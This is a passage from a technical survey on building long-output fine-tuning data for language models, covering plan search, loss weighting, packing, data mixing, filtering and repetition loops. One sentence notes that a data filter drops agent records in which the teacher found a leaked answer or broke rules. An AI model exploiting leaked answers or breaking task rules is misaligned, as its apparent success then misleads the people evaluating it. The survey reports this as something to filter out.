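$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})\right)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The best plan is the one that makes the finished text least surprising.

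Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes a first plan. Then, given the request and the finished text, it proposes more detailed versions of the plan's segments, one segment at a time. The program computes the perplexity of the text under each version and keeps the version with the lowest perplexity. The original segment is also a candidate, so a revision never raises the perplexity. The prompts also encourage phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait", to imitate a person having second thoughts.

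The weakness of this measure is that a plan can also lower perplexity by revealing the text's wording. The prompts tell the model not to copy, but the search will favor plans that contain copied text.

The search usually lengthens the plans but leaves the finished texts unchanged, so any gain in output length has to come from those texts. They come from Reddit writing forums, Project Gutenberg's public-domain books (with GPT-4o writing the requests), and two sets of model-written responses, WildChat and LongWriter-6k. ChatGPT and GPT-4o therefore wrote part of the dataset, although Wang and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid copying a stronger model.

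They mixed the plans with public reasoning traces on mathematics, code and science, 37,000 examples in all, and trained the Qwen3-8B base model on them. With Claude 3.7 as judge, the resulting model, DeepWriter-8B, scored 91.3 on LongBench-Write, compared with 76.5 for LongWriter-8B and 83.1 for GPT-4o. The score dropped to 83.2 when they used the first plans without the search, and to 82.9 with the public traces alone.

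Later measurements are less favorable. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, scored DeepWriter-8B at 85.6 on the same test with the same judge, while Qwen's own chat model from the same base scored 85.2. The two measurements of DeepWriter-8B differ by nearly six points, which also makes the eight-point gain from the search look less certain. Training on half of the dataset did raise a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 74.7 to 83.1.

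Other evidence also suggests modest gains from planning. When Bai and colleagues put AgentWrite's plan before each LongWriter-6k text, the student's overall score rose from 80.5 to 81.4, with a slightly higher length score and a slightly lower quality score. *R2-Write* compared open reasoning models with versions that answer directly and found that reasoning helped with writing, but much less than with mathematics.

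### Joining short examples

Joining short examples takes the least compute of any way to make a long one, because no model has to write new text. *Mosaic-IT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines up to ten random instructions into one and joins their responses in the same order. Some versions add a rule, such as answering in a different order or skipping certain questions. Training takes about 80% less time because one joined example replaces several.

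The responses get only modestly longer. Ten average responses from the Alpaca dataset, for example, total about 440 words. More important, the result is a list of unrelated answers, which gives a student model practice in continuing past the end of one answer but not in developing an argument or a plot over several thousand words. Li and colleagues tested general instruction following, not long writing.

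*Flora* uses the same kind of joining to lengthen the input. It strings together many short questions and answers, then asks a question that requires finding one of them, such as the answer to the question two places after "What's 2+3?". The response is usually short and taken from the original data. One version of the dataset has 93,000 examples averaging 9,500 tokens, and another has 60,000 averaging 14,800. Training on the larger set of 93,000 raised Llama-3-8B's average on LongBench, a test of reading long texts, from 38.9 to 50.7, compared with 47.6 for LongAlpaca. Because only the inputs are long, these results are not evidence about long writing.

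### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Source of quality | Source of length | Need for a stronger model | Copyright exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation (Suri) | Human authors | The original texts | Only for short instructions | High |
| Answers with a document in view (*HSS-Synth*) | A model, with facts from the document | The model's usual response length | Yes, to write the answers | Moderate |
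| Self-Lengthen | The starting model | Repeated expansion | None | Low |
| Added plans (DeepWriting) | Existing human and model texts | The existing texts; the search lengthens only the plan | For the plans and some requests | Varies by source |
| Joined examples (*Mosaic-IT*, *Flora*) | The short examples | The number joined | None | Same as the short examples |

Copyright is an obstacle for backtranslation. About a third of Suri's texts come from Books3, a collection of roughly 197,000 books. Pham and colleagues published only the titles and identifiers of the books they used, with a program that rebuilds the examples for anyone who already has the collection. Having a model write new answers from documents reduces the copyright risk but doesn't remove it. In Peng and colleagues' data, the longest passage that an answer shared with its source was about twice as long when the model could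 see the source as when it could not.

Self-Lengthen avoids the copyright problem and the providers' restrictions on training with their models' outputs, but it can't add knowledge that the starting model lacks. A developer with the rights to well-edited long texts, such as a publisher, has more to gain from backtranslation if the instructions generated for those texts resemble real requests and state a length.

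## Choosing, mixing and weighting long examples in training

A developer who has collected a few thousand long examples still has to decide which to keep, what to mix them with, and how much weight to give each one in training. The weighting is easy to overlook because it takes only a line or two of code.

### How the loss is averaged

During SFT, the training program scores how badly the student predicts each token of a response. This score is the token's loss, $\ell$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the correct token. The program averages the losses over a batch of examples and adjusts the student to bring the average down. It can average by token or by sequence:

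$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{t} \ell_{c,t}}{\sum_{c} N_c}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sequence}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c}\left(\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{t}\ell_{c,t}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of responses in the batch, $N_c$ is the number of tokens in response $c$, and $\ell_{c,t}$ is the loss on its token $t$. Averaging by sequence works out a separate average for each response and then averages those.

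In a batch with one response of 8,000 tokens and seven of 200 tokens, averaging the loss by token gives every token a weight of 1/9,400, so the long response has 85% of the total weight. Averaging by sequence gives each response one eighth of the total weight. Each token in the long response then has a weight of 1/64,000, which is one fortieth of the 1/1,600 for a token in a short response.

Averaging the loss by sequence reduces the influence of each token in a long response. This matters for long writing because most of those tokens come after the point where an ordinary response would have ended, and only they train the student model to keep writing. Bai and colleagues found that averaging by sequence gave worse results on long outputs, so they averaged by token instead, though they published no scores for the comparison.

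Averaging by token can let long outputs dominate training, as NVIDIA found with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Fine-tuning in a single stage made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. NVIDIA instead averaged by token in one stage, which built up the model's reasoning, and then by conversation in another, which gave short outputs more weight. The model recovered on short answers and kept its reasoning. But the later stage also added training data of up to 512,000 tokens, so the change in averaging may not fully explain the improvement.

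The effect also occurs outside SFT. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that this one line of code can make two runs with the same data and settings diverge, with one drifting towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones.

*LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) uses a compromise for a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It weights each example's tokens by one over the square root of the number of masked tokens. If the rule used response length instead, the example batch would work out as follows.

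| Averaging | Share of total weight on the long response | Weight of its tokens relative to those in a short response |
|---|---|---|
| By token | 85% | 1 |
| Square-root compromise | 47% | about 1/6 |
| By sequence | 12.5% | 1/40 |

### Packing

When developers train on several GPUs at once, a GPU that has only short examples sits idle until the one with the longest example finishes. Packing avoids most of this waste by joining examples end to end until they fill a fixed length, such as 32,000 tokens. The training program blocks attention between the joined examples, so the student predicts each token only from its own example.

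Packing saves a lot of training time when example lengths vary widely. In *LongAlign*, it cut training time for a six-billion-parameter model from 45 hours to 21, and for a 13-billion-parameter model from 117 hours to 41. Sorting the data so that each batch held examples of similar length saved about as much time.

Packing also changes the weights unless the developer corrects for it. The simplest code averages the loss over the tokens in each pack, then over the packs. Suppose the 8,000-token response fills one pack and the seven short ones, 1,400 tokens in total, share another. Each pack gets half the weight, so a token in the long response counts for 1/16,000 and a token in a short one for 1/2,800. Packing the same examples differently would change these weights.

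*LongAlign* multiplies each response's summed loss by $K/(N_i M)$, where $K$ is the number of packs, $N_i$ is the number of tokens in the response and $M$ is the number of responses in the batch. Averaging over the packs then gives exactly the sequence average. *LongAlign* reports a gain of 10%, but scores on its test of 50 long-input questions rose by 7.8% for one model and 3.6% for another, and scores on a second benchmark rose by less than 1%.

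*LongAlign* and *LongWriter* share several authors, but *LongAlign* averages the loss by sequence and *LongWriter* by token, probably because their data differ. LongAlign-10k's answers average 182 tokens, and ordinary chat responses are often longer, so averaging by token would have given the long-input examples little influence. LongWriter-6k's responses are far longer than ordinary ones, so averaging by token gives them more influence.

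### What 6,000 long examples did

Bai and colleagues packed LongWriter-6k and 180,000 ordinary chat examples into 32,000-token sequences and trained on the whole mixture four times. Judging from the number of training steps, one pass covered roughly 160 to 200 million tokens. The long examples made up 3% of the mixture by count but probably supplied between a fifth and a third of the tokens. Averaging the loss by example rather than by token would have cut their weight to 3%.

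The long examples raised LongWriter-9B's overall score on LongBench-Write from 62.6 to 80.5. LongWriter-8B, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 79.8. Most of the gain came from length, but quality also rose, mainly in breadth and depth. The table compares quality scores with those of the teacher, GPT-4o, which used AgentWrite for requests of 2,000 words or more and a single call for shorter ones.

| Requested length (words) | GLM-4-9B without long examples | LongWriter-9B | GPT-4o, the teacher |
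|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 94.6 |
| 500–2,000 | 79.6 | 84.8 | 93.6 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| 4,000–20,000 | 71.9 | 77.3 | 87.5 |

It is tempting to blame long writing for the student's ten-point shortfall on the longest requests (77.3 against 87.5), but the gap is already more than eight points on requests for under 500 words. Most of it probably reflects a nine-billion-parameter model competing with GPT-4o, which was also the judge. Only about two points of the gap seem to come with length. (Preference training later closed part of it.)

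The long examples didn't make the student long-winded. On requests for under 500 words, its length score was 83.9 with them and 83.8 without.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the parts of the students' long texts were related to each other. They measured how well two other models could predict each token from the preceding text in about 100 texts longer than 8,192 tokens. Predictions improved later in the texts, as they should if later parts depend on earlier ones. But repetition also makes a text easier to predict, so the test can't rule out padding.

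Besides the shortage of very long examples, the packing length may have helped keep the students' longest outputs between 10,000 and 20,000 words. At Wu and colleagues' ratio of tokens to words, a 32,000-token pack holds about 21,000 English words, so the longest English examples would not have fitted whole.

Putting AgentWrite's plan before each training text made little overall difference. Bai and colleagues removed the plan from the student's answers before scoring. The length score rose from 78.6 to 80.9, while quality fell from 82.3 to 81.8. Quality rose by five points on requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words and fell by two on longer ones, but with about 30 requests in each group, these changes look like noise. They suggest that the student had already learned to plan implicitly from the finished texts.

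### Selecting 666 examples out of 6,000

LongWriter-6k went into training almost unfiltered. In *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found that 70.9% of its examples have instructions that state no length, so the student model can't learn from them to match a requested length. In many others, the response is far from the stated length. For example, one user asked for a 50,000-word romance about vampires and werewolves, and the response has 16,199 words. Some responses are refusals.

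Removing every example without a requested length left 1,748. Scoring those with LongBench-Write's length formula and dropping any below 80 left 666. A score of at least 80 means the response is between 71% and 160% of the requested length.

Surprisingly, 62% of the examples with a stated length failed this check, even though AgentWrite averaged 86.8 on the same formula for the longest LongBench-Write requests. Real users sometimes ask for lengths far beyond what AgentWrite can reach, and a program that extracts lengths from messy requests may also pick up the wrong number.

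Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which was already trained for chat, on several mixtures of long and ordinary examples, averaging the loss over tokens. The ordinary examples came from two open datasets written by a larger Qwen2 model.

| Training data | Epochs | Overall score | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 67.4 | 48.9 | 85.9 |
| All 6,000 long, 6,000 ordinary | 2 | 66.4 | 52.8 | 80.0 |
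| All 6,000 long, 180,000 ordinary | 1 | 72.0 | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| 666 long only | 4 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| 666 long, 13,320 ordinary | 2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 83.4 |

Training on the 666 examples gave much better results than training on the full 6,000. With the same recipe as the last row, GLM-4-9B-Chat's score rose from 67.8 to 79.9, almost matching LongWriter-9B's 80.5. It used about 28,000 training examples (counting repeats), compared with 744,000 for LongWriter-9B. This comparison overstates the reduction in training, because GLM-4-9B-Chat had already been through a full round of fine-tuning, while LongWriter-9B started from the base model.

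Chen and colleagues also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.8 to 82.8 by adding two more epochs on the 666 examples alone, with smaller adjustments to the model at each step. (The paper's scores for that model before the extra epochs are identical to GLM-4-9B-Chat's, which is almost certainly a copying error.)

These results are good evidence that a developer starting from a finished chat model needs only a few hundred long examples. They are weaker evidence that the filtering caused the gain, because the mixtures differ in size, epochs and share of ordinary data all at once, and no run used 666 randomly chosen examples. Every LongBench-Write request also states a length, so the filter kept the examples most like the test. A developer whose users rarely state a length may want some of the other 70.9%.

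Quality fell below the original model's 85.9 with every mixture. Adding ordinary examples raised both the length score and the overall score, perhaps because about half the test requests are for under 2,000 words and ordinary data keep the student's short answers short.

### How much long data to mix in

Most of the evidence for long outputs comes from the mixtures that Bai's and Chen's teams tried, and neither team varied the share of long examples while keeping everything else fixed. Researchers have tested the share more carefully for long inputs, and their answers range from none of the data to most of it.

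Meta found in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that fine-tuning on short data alone badly damaged the long-context abilities the model had gained in pretraining. Mixing in 0.1% synthetic long-context data, mostly question answering, summarization and reasoning over code, gave the best balance between performance on short- and long-context benchmarks.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) got a different result with their model ProLong in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*. They trained Llama-3-8B on 40 billion more tokens, mostly from long documents, then fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of conversations averaging 1,200 tokens. In some runs they replaced part of UltraChat with synthetic questions, retrieval tasks and summaries based on long documents. The shares below are by token count, and each average covers six kinds of long-input task.

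| Synthetic share of tokens | Average score | Looking up a value in a 512,000-token file | Questions about a 512,000-token book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 | 65.7 | 49.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 | 61.5 | 45.3 |
| 3% | 53.5 | 62.0 | 44.8 |
| 10% | 53.9 | 70.3 | 41.7 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 45.8 | 42.3 |

Scores clearly fell with 50% synthetic data. The drop at 1% was only 1.6 points, and scores didn't fall steadily after that, since the look-up task score was highest at 10%. Small amounts of synthetic data seem not to have helped ProLong and may have hurt it slightly. Using the larger Llama-3-70B to write the data did not change the finding.

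Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. Earlier teams may have trained too little on long documents before fine-tuning, in which case their synthetic data made up the shortfall. Alternatively, Meta's short instruction data were far more extensive than UltraChat, and prolonged training on short examples may weaken a model's long-context ability unless some long ones are mixed in.

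How the share of long examples is counted may also matter. If Meta's 0.1% is a share of examples, and the long examples have 16,000 tokens each against 1,000 for the rest, the long examples make up about 1.6% of the tokens. Their share of the loss is different, because the program computes the loss only on responses, and a long-input example has very few response tokens.

Other teams use far more long data. *LongSkywork* (2024) reports the best results with 20% ordinary data in a final stage of long-context fine-tuning, after a separate stage of ordinary fine-tuning. *LongAlign* added up to 20,000 long-input examples to 76,000 ordinary conversations. Results on long tasks improved up to about 10,000 examples and then levelled off, with no loss on short tasks. *Instella* mixed short and long data in a ratio of 4 to 6 and states that its finding contradicts Gao and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues'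 first explanation doesn't account for the difference, because Instella had also been trained on long documents before fine-tuning.

No published ratio is therefore safe to copy to another model. Zheng and colleagues found that long-input data teach a model to rely on the text it is given, while short data teach it to rely on what it already knows. They recommend mixing the two but say they have no principled way to set the proportions.

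The type of long data matters as well as the amount. In one pretraining mixture for a code model, most of the longest examples were reasoning traces, which pushed the model towards reasoning-style outputs at the expense of other long-context skills, so the developers cut them back (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). A student model meant to write reports could develop the same problem if its long training examples are mostly reasoning traces, which are the easiest long outputs to collect.

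### Dropping unfinished or failed outputs

In 2026 several teams tested whether it helps to discard teacher outputs that are unfinished or wrong, and they got conflicting results. They used records of agents that work through the command line, where a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt a large set of synthetic tasks and trained Qwen3-8B on the records of those attempts. They tested the trained model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

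| Records kept | Number | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Only those the teacher finished | 104,603 | 6.7% |
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% |

Pi and colleagues suggest that failed attempts teach the student to recognize and recover from errors. But filtering them out removed more than half of the data, and they found that scores rose with the amount of data. They didn't compare against a random subset of the same size, so the experiment can't show whether the failures helped or the student just needed more examples. On another collection, where the filter removed only 13% of the records, the difference in scores was within the margin of error.

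*CLI-Universe* (2026) reports the opposite on the same benchmark. Qwen3-32B solved 33.4% of tasks after training on 6,000 successful records and 28.2% after training on all 10,000, including the failures. The filtered set gave the better result despite being smaller, which makes this cleaner evidence against training on the failed outputs in that dataset.

The size of the student doesn't explain why the two differ. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter student solved only 3.5% of tasks after training on 2,500 failed records, compared with 10.5% after training on 8,100 successful records from the same teacher. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the failures did well, even beating one trained on 8,100 successes from Claude Opus 4.6. If size were the explanation, Pi and colleagues' small student should have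 been the one that gained from filtering.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found that discarding failed teacher attempts made no clear difference on two other tasks. The paper suggests that long attempts often mean the teacher was struggling, which would make their late steps poor examples to imitate.

A developer can also judge a record by its content instead of its outcome. The filter in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) drops successful records in which the teacher found a leaked answer or broke the rules, and any record in which the teacher kept ignoring the computer's feedback. The filter can keep a failed record that contains good diagnosis and error correction.

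Truncating the reasoning in training examples can hurt a student model more than removing it. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on full reasoning completed 41.5% of its web tasks, and one trained with the reasoning removed completed 33.6%. A student trained with each block of reasoning cut to 500 characters completed 31.0%, and one with blocks cut to 250 characters completed 26.8%.

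Removing the middle of a reasoning trace can work, however. In a pilot study, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that a student did better on three benchmarks when trained on only the beginning and end of each trace than when trained on the whole trace. The middle of a trace tends to be repetitive. The cuts kept the conclusion and fell at paragraph breaks, so no sentence stopped halfway.

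These results are only a rough guide for long prose. A failed coding attempt still contains dozens of sensible steps, but a story cut off in the middle of chapter 4 gives the student model a wrong example of how a story ends, as happened with Suri. It still makes sense to drop truncated prose, and the developer loses little data if the output limit was high enough.

### Picking the longest responses

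Training examples can be selected by length alone. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 responses. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat one trained on all of Alpaca in 72% of comparisons and lost in 15%. It also beat models trained on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated highest and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected and partly written by hand.

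Selecting examples by length improved the dataset even though the long ones weren't better written. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of them 3.5 out of 5, well below the 4.5 or more that it gave the top-rated set.

- **More training material.** With the number of examples fixed at 1,000, longer ones supply more tokens to learn from. The longest Alpaca responses average 257 tokens and the top-rated ones 64, so the student had about four times as much text to learn from.
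- **Harder to memorize.** Zhao and colleagues suggest that a student can memorize short answers, but has to learn the general style of longer ones.
- **Longer answers at test time.** The student's own answers averaged 225 tokens, compared with 86 for the one trained on all of Alpaca, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the judges' preference for longer answers explained the whole result. They blocked the end-of-sequence token for the first 150 tokens so that the rival models wrote answers of similar length. GPT-4 still preferred the student trained on the longest examples to the model trained on all of Alpaca, by 66% to 17%. Human raters, told to ignore length, also preferred it in 71% of 425 comparisons. Blocking the token was somewhat unfair to the rivals, though, because forcing a model to continue past the point where it would normally stop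 tends to produce poor text.

*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) supports the idea that there is more to learn from longer text. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of an Alpaca text and the number of features active in it. Part of this correlation is expected, because a longer text has more chances to activate any feature. The study also found that the longest responses are not always the best choice.

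The advantage of long examples also depends on limiting training sets by number of examples. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) instead fixes the number of training tokens and ranks examples by estimated value divided by length raised to a power, usually 1.6. A 1,000-token example therefore needs about 120 times the value of a 50-token one to rank equally. The rule worked well for general fine-tuning in the paper's tests, but it would remove nearly every example from a set like LongWriter-6k.

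A filter can also remove long examples even when length is not one of its criteria. One common method keeps the responses to which a model assigns the highest average probability. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined such methods on reasoning data and found that the selected responses averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones 15,400. The difference came from the length of the individual reasoning steps, not the quality of the reasoning. Quality filtering of long-output data should therefore include a comparison of lengths before and after.

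The "long" responses in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were about 257 tokens, roughly a thirtieth of the length of the average LongWriter-6k response. Their result is a reason to keep the longer responses in an ordinary dataset, but it provides little evidence about whether a 10,000-word example is better than a 5,000-word one.

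## Repetition and declining quality in long texts

A 10,000-word response is a better training example than a 5,000-word one only if its second half is about as good as its first. Long model-written texts often get worse as they go on, in several ways:

- **Loops.** The model writes the same phrase, sentence or paragraph again and again, often until it reaches the token limit.
- **Restatement.** The words change but the point does not, as in a summary at the end of every section.
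- **Contradiction.** A later passage conflicts with an earlier one, as when a dead character speaks.
- **Drift.** The text moves away from the topic or from the user's instructions.
- **Monotonous structure.** Every chapter opens with the weather, say, and closes with the hero gazing at the horizon.

### Counting repeated phrases

Loops are the only one of these failures that a simple program can catch reliably. The usual measure is the n-gram repetition ratio. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, and the ratio is

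$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The text "the plan is good the plan is good" has eight words and so seven bigrams, or pairs of neighboring words: "the plan", "plan is", "is good", "good the", "the plan", "plan is", "is good". Three of the seven repeat an earlier pair, so the ratio is 3/7, or about 0.43. With runs of four words, one of five is a repeat, so the ratio is 0.2.

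Good prose also repeats short word sequences such as "of the", and longer texts contain more of these repeats. A fair comparison of repetition therefore counts longer sequences in passages of equal length.

The measure misses repetition that is reworded. "The plan is good. The proposal is sound." has seven distinct bigrams and scores 0, although the second sentence adds nothing. The measure would miss most of the summaries that AgentWrite's pieces often added for the same reason. It can also miss contradictions, drift and monotonous structure, since none of these requires repeated words.

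### Contradiction and drift

*Lost in Stories* found that the number of contradictions in a generated story rises roughly in proportion to its length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proportional rise means that contradictions per page stay about the same, so it isn't evidence that quality declines as a story gets longer.

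In the stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from a running summary for Wan and Chen, contradictions per 10,000 words rose by only 29% between 10,000 and 100,000 words, and most of that rise came by 20,000 words. If each new passage were equally likely to contradict every earlier one, the rate would have risen about tenfold.

Drift is easier to measure when the instructions specify what belongs where. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) asked models from 2024 to describe, for example, all 100 floors of a skyscraper. Each request included seven special instructions, such as putting a gym on the 34th floor or a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. The models followed the instructions fairly well early in the text, but their accuracy fell after about 4,000 tokens. Some described the first few floors correctly and then departed from the plan. They had the most trouble with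 instructions that applied at intervals.

Wu and colleagues also found significant repetition in about 45% of the long outputs. In a year-long diary, for instance, the events became more alike even though the dates and places changed. The 45% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because a diary with an entry for each day is prone to repetition and the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and makes loops more common.

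### How a loop keeps itself going

In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a sentence rose almost steadily as the sentence was repeated. The effect was stronger for sentences that had a higher probability at the start.

Small increases in the probability of each token can greatly raise the chance that a whole sentence repeats. Suppose that a ten-token sentence has just appeared twice, and that the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9. The chance of a third appearance is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the third appearance raises each probability to 0.99, the chance of a fourth is about 90%. At 0.999 per token it is 99%, and chance alone will rarely end the loop.

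In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of 23 models during repetition and ordinary writing, and found that the two occupied separate regions. In the examples they plot, the model's state moves into the repetition region as the repeated phrase begins and then stays there. Some of this separation results from their having selected the internal units that best distinguished repetition from ordinary text.

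They then followed these repetition regions through further training. Supervised fine-tuning changed the regions themselves, while training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often the model entered them. If that holds generally, the examples in a fine-tuning set can affect how a model loops as well as how long it writes.

### Repetition in the training data

Older evidence suggests that training data is a major cause of loops. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues reported a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and loops in the output. When they made the model ignore some of the repeated words during training, it looped much less, which is stronger evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

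In a more recent study, *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on synthetic examples of financial writing. They trained one version on about 1,000 examples and another on 3,500 of the same kind. The second version repeated one sentence pattern until it hit the output limit on all 27 synthetic inputs they inspected, but seldom did so on excerpts from real company filings. A third version, trained on 3,500 examples of mixed kinds, including question answering and calculation, did not show the problem.

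Li and Liu blame overfitting. They argue that the model had learned the sentence structure of the synthetic summaries but not when to stop. The comparison with the mixed set supports this explanation, since both sets were the same size. However, the repetition in their data was between examples, which all looked alike, whereas the 2023 work concerned repeated words within the training text. Li and Liu also used greedy decoding and fine-tuned each version only once, so other settings might have given fewer loops.

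The loops also made the model look better on the study's main measure, the share of summaries with invented sums of money, because a model that repeats one sentence throughout its output has little room to invent anything. The share was 64.6% for the looping model and 82.5% for the version trained on 1,000 examples.

Developers can check a dataset for repetition before training. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted the results of over 1,300 fine-tuning runs from features of the data and of a short trial run. N-gram repetition was one of the 24 features kept from more than 50 candidates. But the study mainly predicted accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so it provides little evidence about whether repetitive training data makes models loop in long texts.

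No one has yet trained the same model on long prose responses with more or less repetition and counted the loops in its output. Until someone does, removing looped texts from a dataset is an easy precaution with reasonable support. The argument for removing restated points relies on the general rule that student models imitate their training text.

### Sixteen thousand tokens without stopping

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (November 2026), Roush, Nguyen and colleagues look for the cause of declining quality in how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. They blocked the end-of-sequence marker and made ten open models, from one billion to about 120 billion parameters, write 16,000 tokens of fiction from each of eight prompts. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1,500-token stretches on a scale of 1 to 10.

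With the ordinary setting, the texts' scores fell from about 5 at the start to about 2.5 at the end, and the sampling method hardly affected them. Most of the texts also ended in loops. Under Roush and colleagues' strict definition, a text ends in a loop if, from some point on, at least 80% of the remaining 1,000-token stretches consist largely of repeated 32-token runs. With five of the seven sampling methods, 95% to 100% of texts met that definition.

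The "ordinary setting" is a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program divides the model's raw score for each token, called a logit, by the temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. At temperature 2, the odds between any two tokens are the square root of what they were at temperature 1. Suppose that 100,000 tokens are each a million times less likely than the favorite. At temperature 1 they have a tenth of the favorite's probability between them. At temperature 2 each is only a thousand times less likely, and together they have 100 times the favorite's probability.

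A sampling rule keeps the program from picking unlikely tokens by discarding them first. Some rules stop working when the temperature rises, because they are applied to probabilities that the higher temperature has already flattened.

| Sampling rule | Tokens it keeps | Median number kept, temperature 1 | Median number kept, temperature 2 | Opening score at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | The likeliest tokens that together have 90% of the probability | 2 | about 90,000 | between 1 and 2 |
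| Top-k 50 | The 50 likeliest | about 50 | about 50 | between 1 and 2 |
| Min-p 0.1 | Those at least a tenth as likely as the favorite | 1 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Top-nσ 1 | Those with logits within one standard deviation of the highest | 1 | 1 | 5.1 |

At temperature 2, the first two rules produced incoherent text from the first paragraph on. Top-nσ scored about the same as at temperature 1, because dividing every logit by 2 halves both the standard deviation and each token's distance from the top logit, so the rule keeps the same tokens. Top-k fails even though its list never grows, because the list always includes some poor candidates and the higher temperature makes them more likely.

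Roush and colleagues checked whether the extra tokens caused the collapse in a shorter test with four models, where they reversed the order by choosing the candidate tokens at temperature 1 and only then raising the temperature. Min-p and two other rules kept their usual quality up to temperature 3, but top-p recovered only partly and top-k hardly at all.

The finding also holds without a model judge. In one experiment, coding agents based on the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B tried to fix 100 software bugs at temperature 2, and their fixes were checked with the software's own tests. The agents fixed none of the bugs with top-p and 51 with top-nσ.

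### What sampling does and doesn't explain

The training data can't explain the collapse at high temperature, because the same trained model wrote incoherent text under one sampling rule and ordinary text under another. When a fine-tuned model writes nonsense in long outputs, it makes sense to check the sampling settings before rebuilding the dataset.

A developer who raises the teacher's temperature to get more varied responses may fill the dataset with garbled text. Very low randomness can cause repetition instead. On two sets of difficult mathematics problems, 50% to 61% of the reasoning traces that small models wrote with greedy decoding ended in a loop, compared with 3% to 21% with top-nσ sampling.

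Changing the rule for discarding unlikely tokens would not have helped with the slow decline at ordinary temperature, because every such rule gave much the same curve. Top-nσ at temperature 2 also ended at 2.4, and 71% of its texts still looped.

Reducing the loops did not improve quality either. Roush and colleagues added a repetition penalty called DRY, which makes a token less likely if it would extend a sequence already in the text. At temperature 1, it cut the share of looping texts from 95–100% to 27–38%. The texts were more varied, but their quality scores moved by at most 0.2 points. Always keeping at least two candidate tokens did almost nothing at temperature 1, because a second candidate with a probability of one in a million is almost never picked. At that probability, a model would have less than a 2% chance of leaving its loop over 16,000 tokens.

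Part of the decline comes from forcing the models to continue. When nine of the models could stop on their own and received the message "Continue." each time they did, the final stretches scored 3.8 to 4.5 instead of about 2.5, and looping with top-p fell from 95% of texts to 50%. When models were asked for at least 2,000 words and could stop naturally, 90% to 93% of texts had no loop at the end and no stretch that scored below 6 for coherence. Newer models also did better when forced to continue. Six of them, mostly Qwen3.5 models and their contemporaries, looped in 56% to 81% of texts at temperature 1.

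The remaining decline fits the training-data explanation fairly well. A model trained on few long responses has seen little text at the 12,000th token, and blocking the end-of-text marker pushes it past the point where it learned to stop. Bai and colleagues saw the same decline when they blocked the marker in GLM-4-9B-chat. But the study doesn't test this explanation, since it compared finished models and trained none of them on long examples. Training the same base model with and without such examples, then scoring each part of its output, would show whether they reduce the decline.

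The judge scored each stretch separately. This works for finding loops and incoherent sentences, but it is a poor way to find points repeated 10,000 tokens apart or a character whose name has changed since chapter 1.

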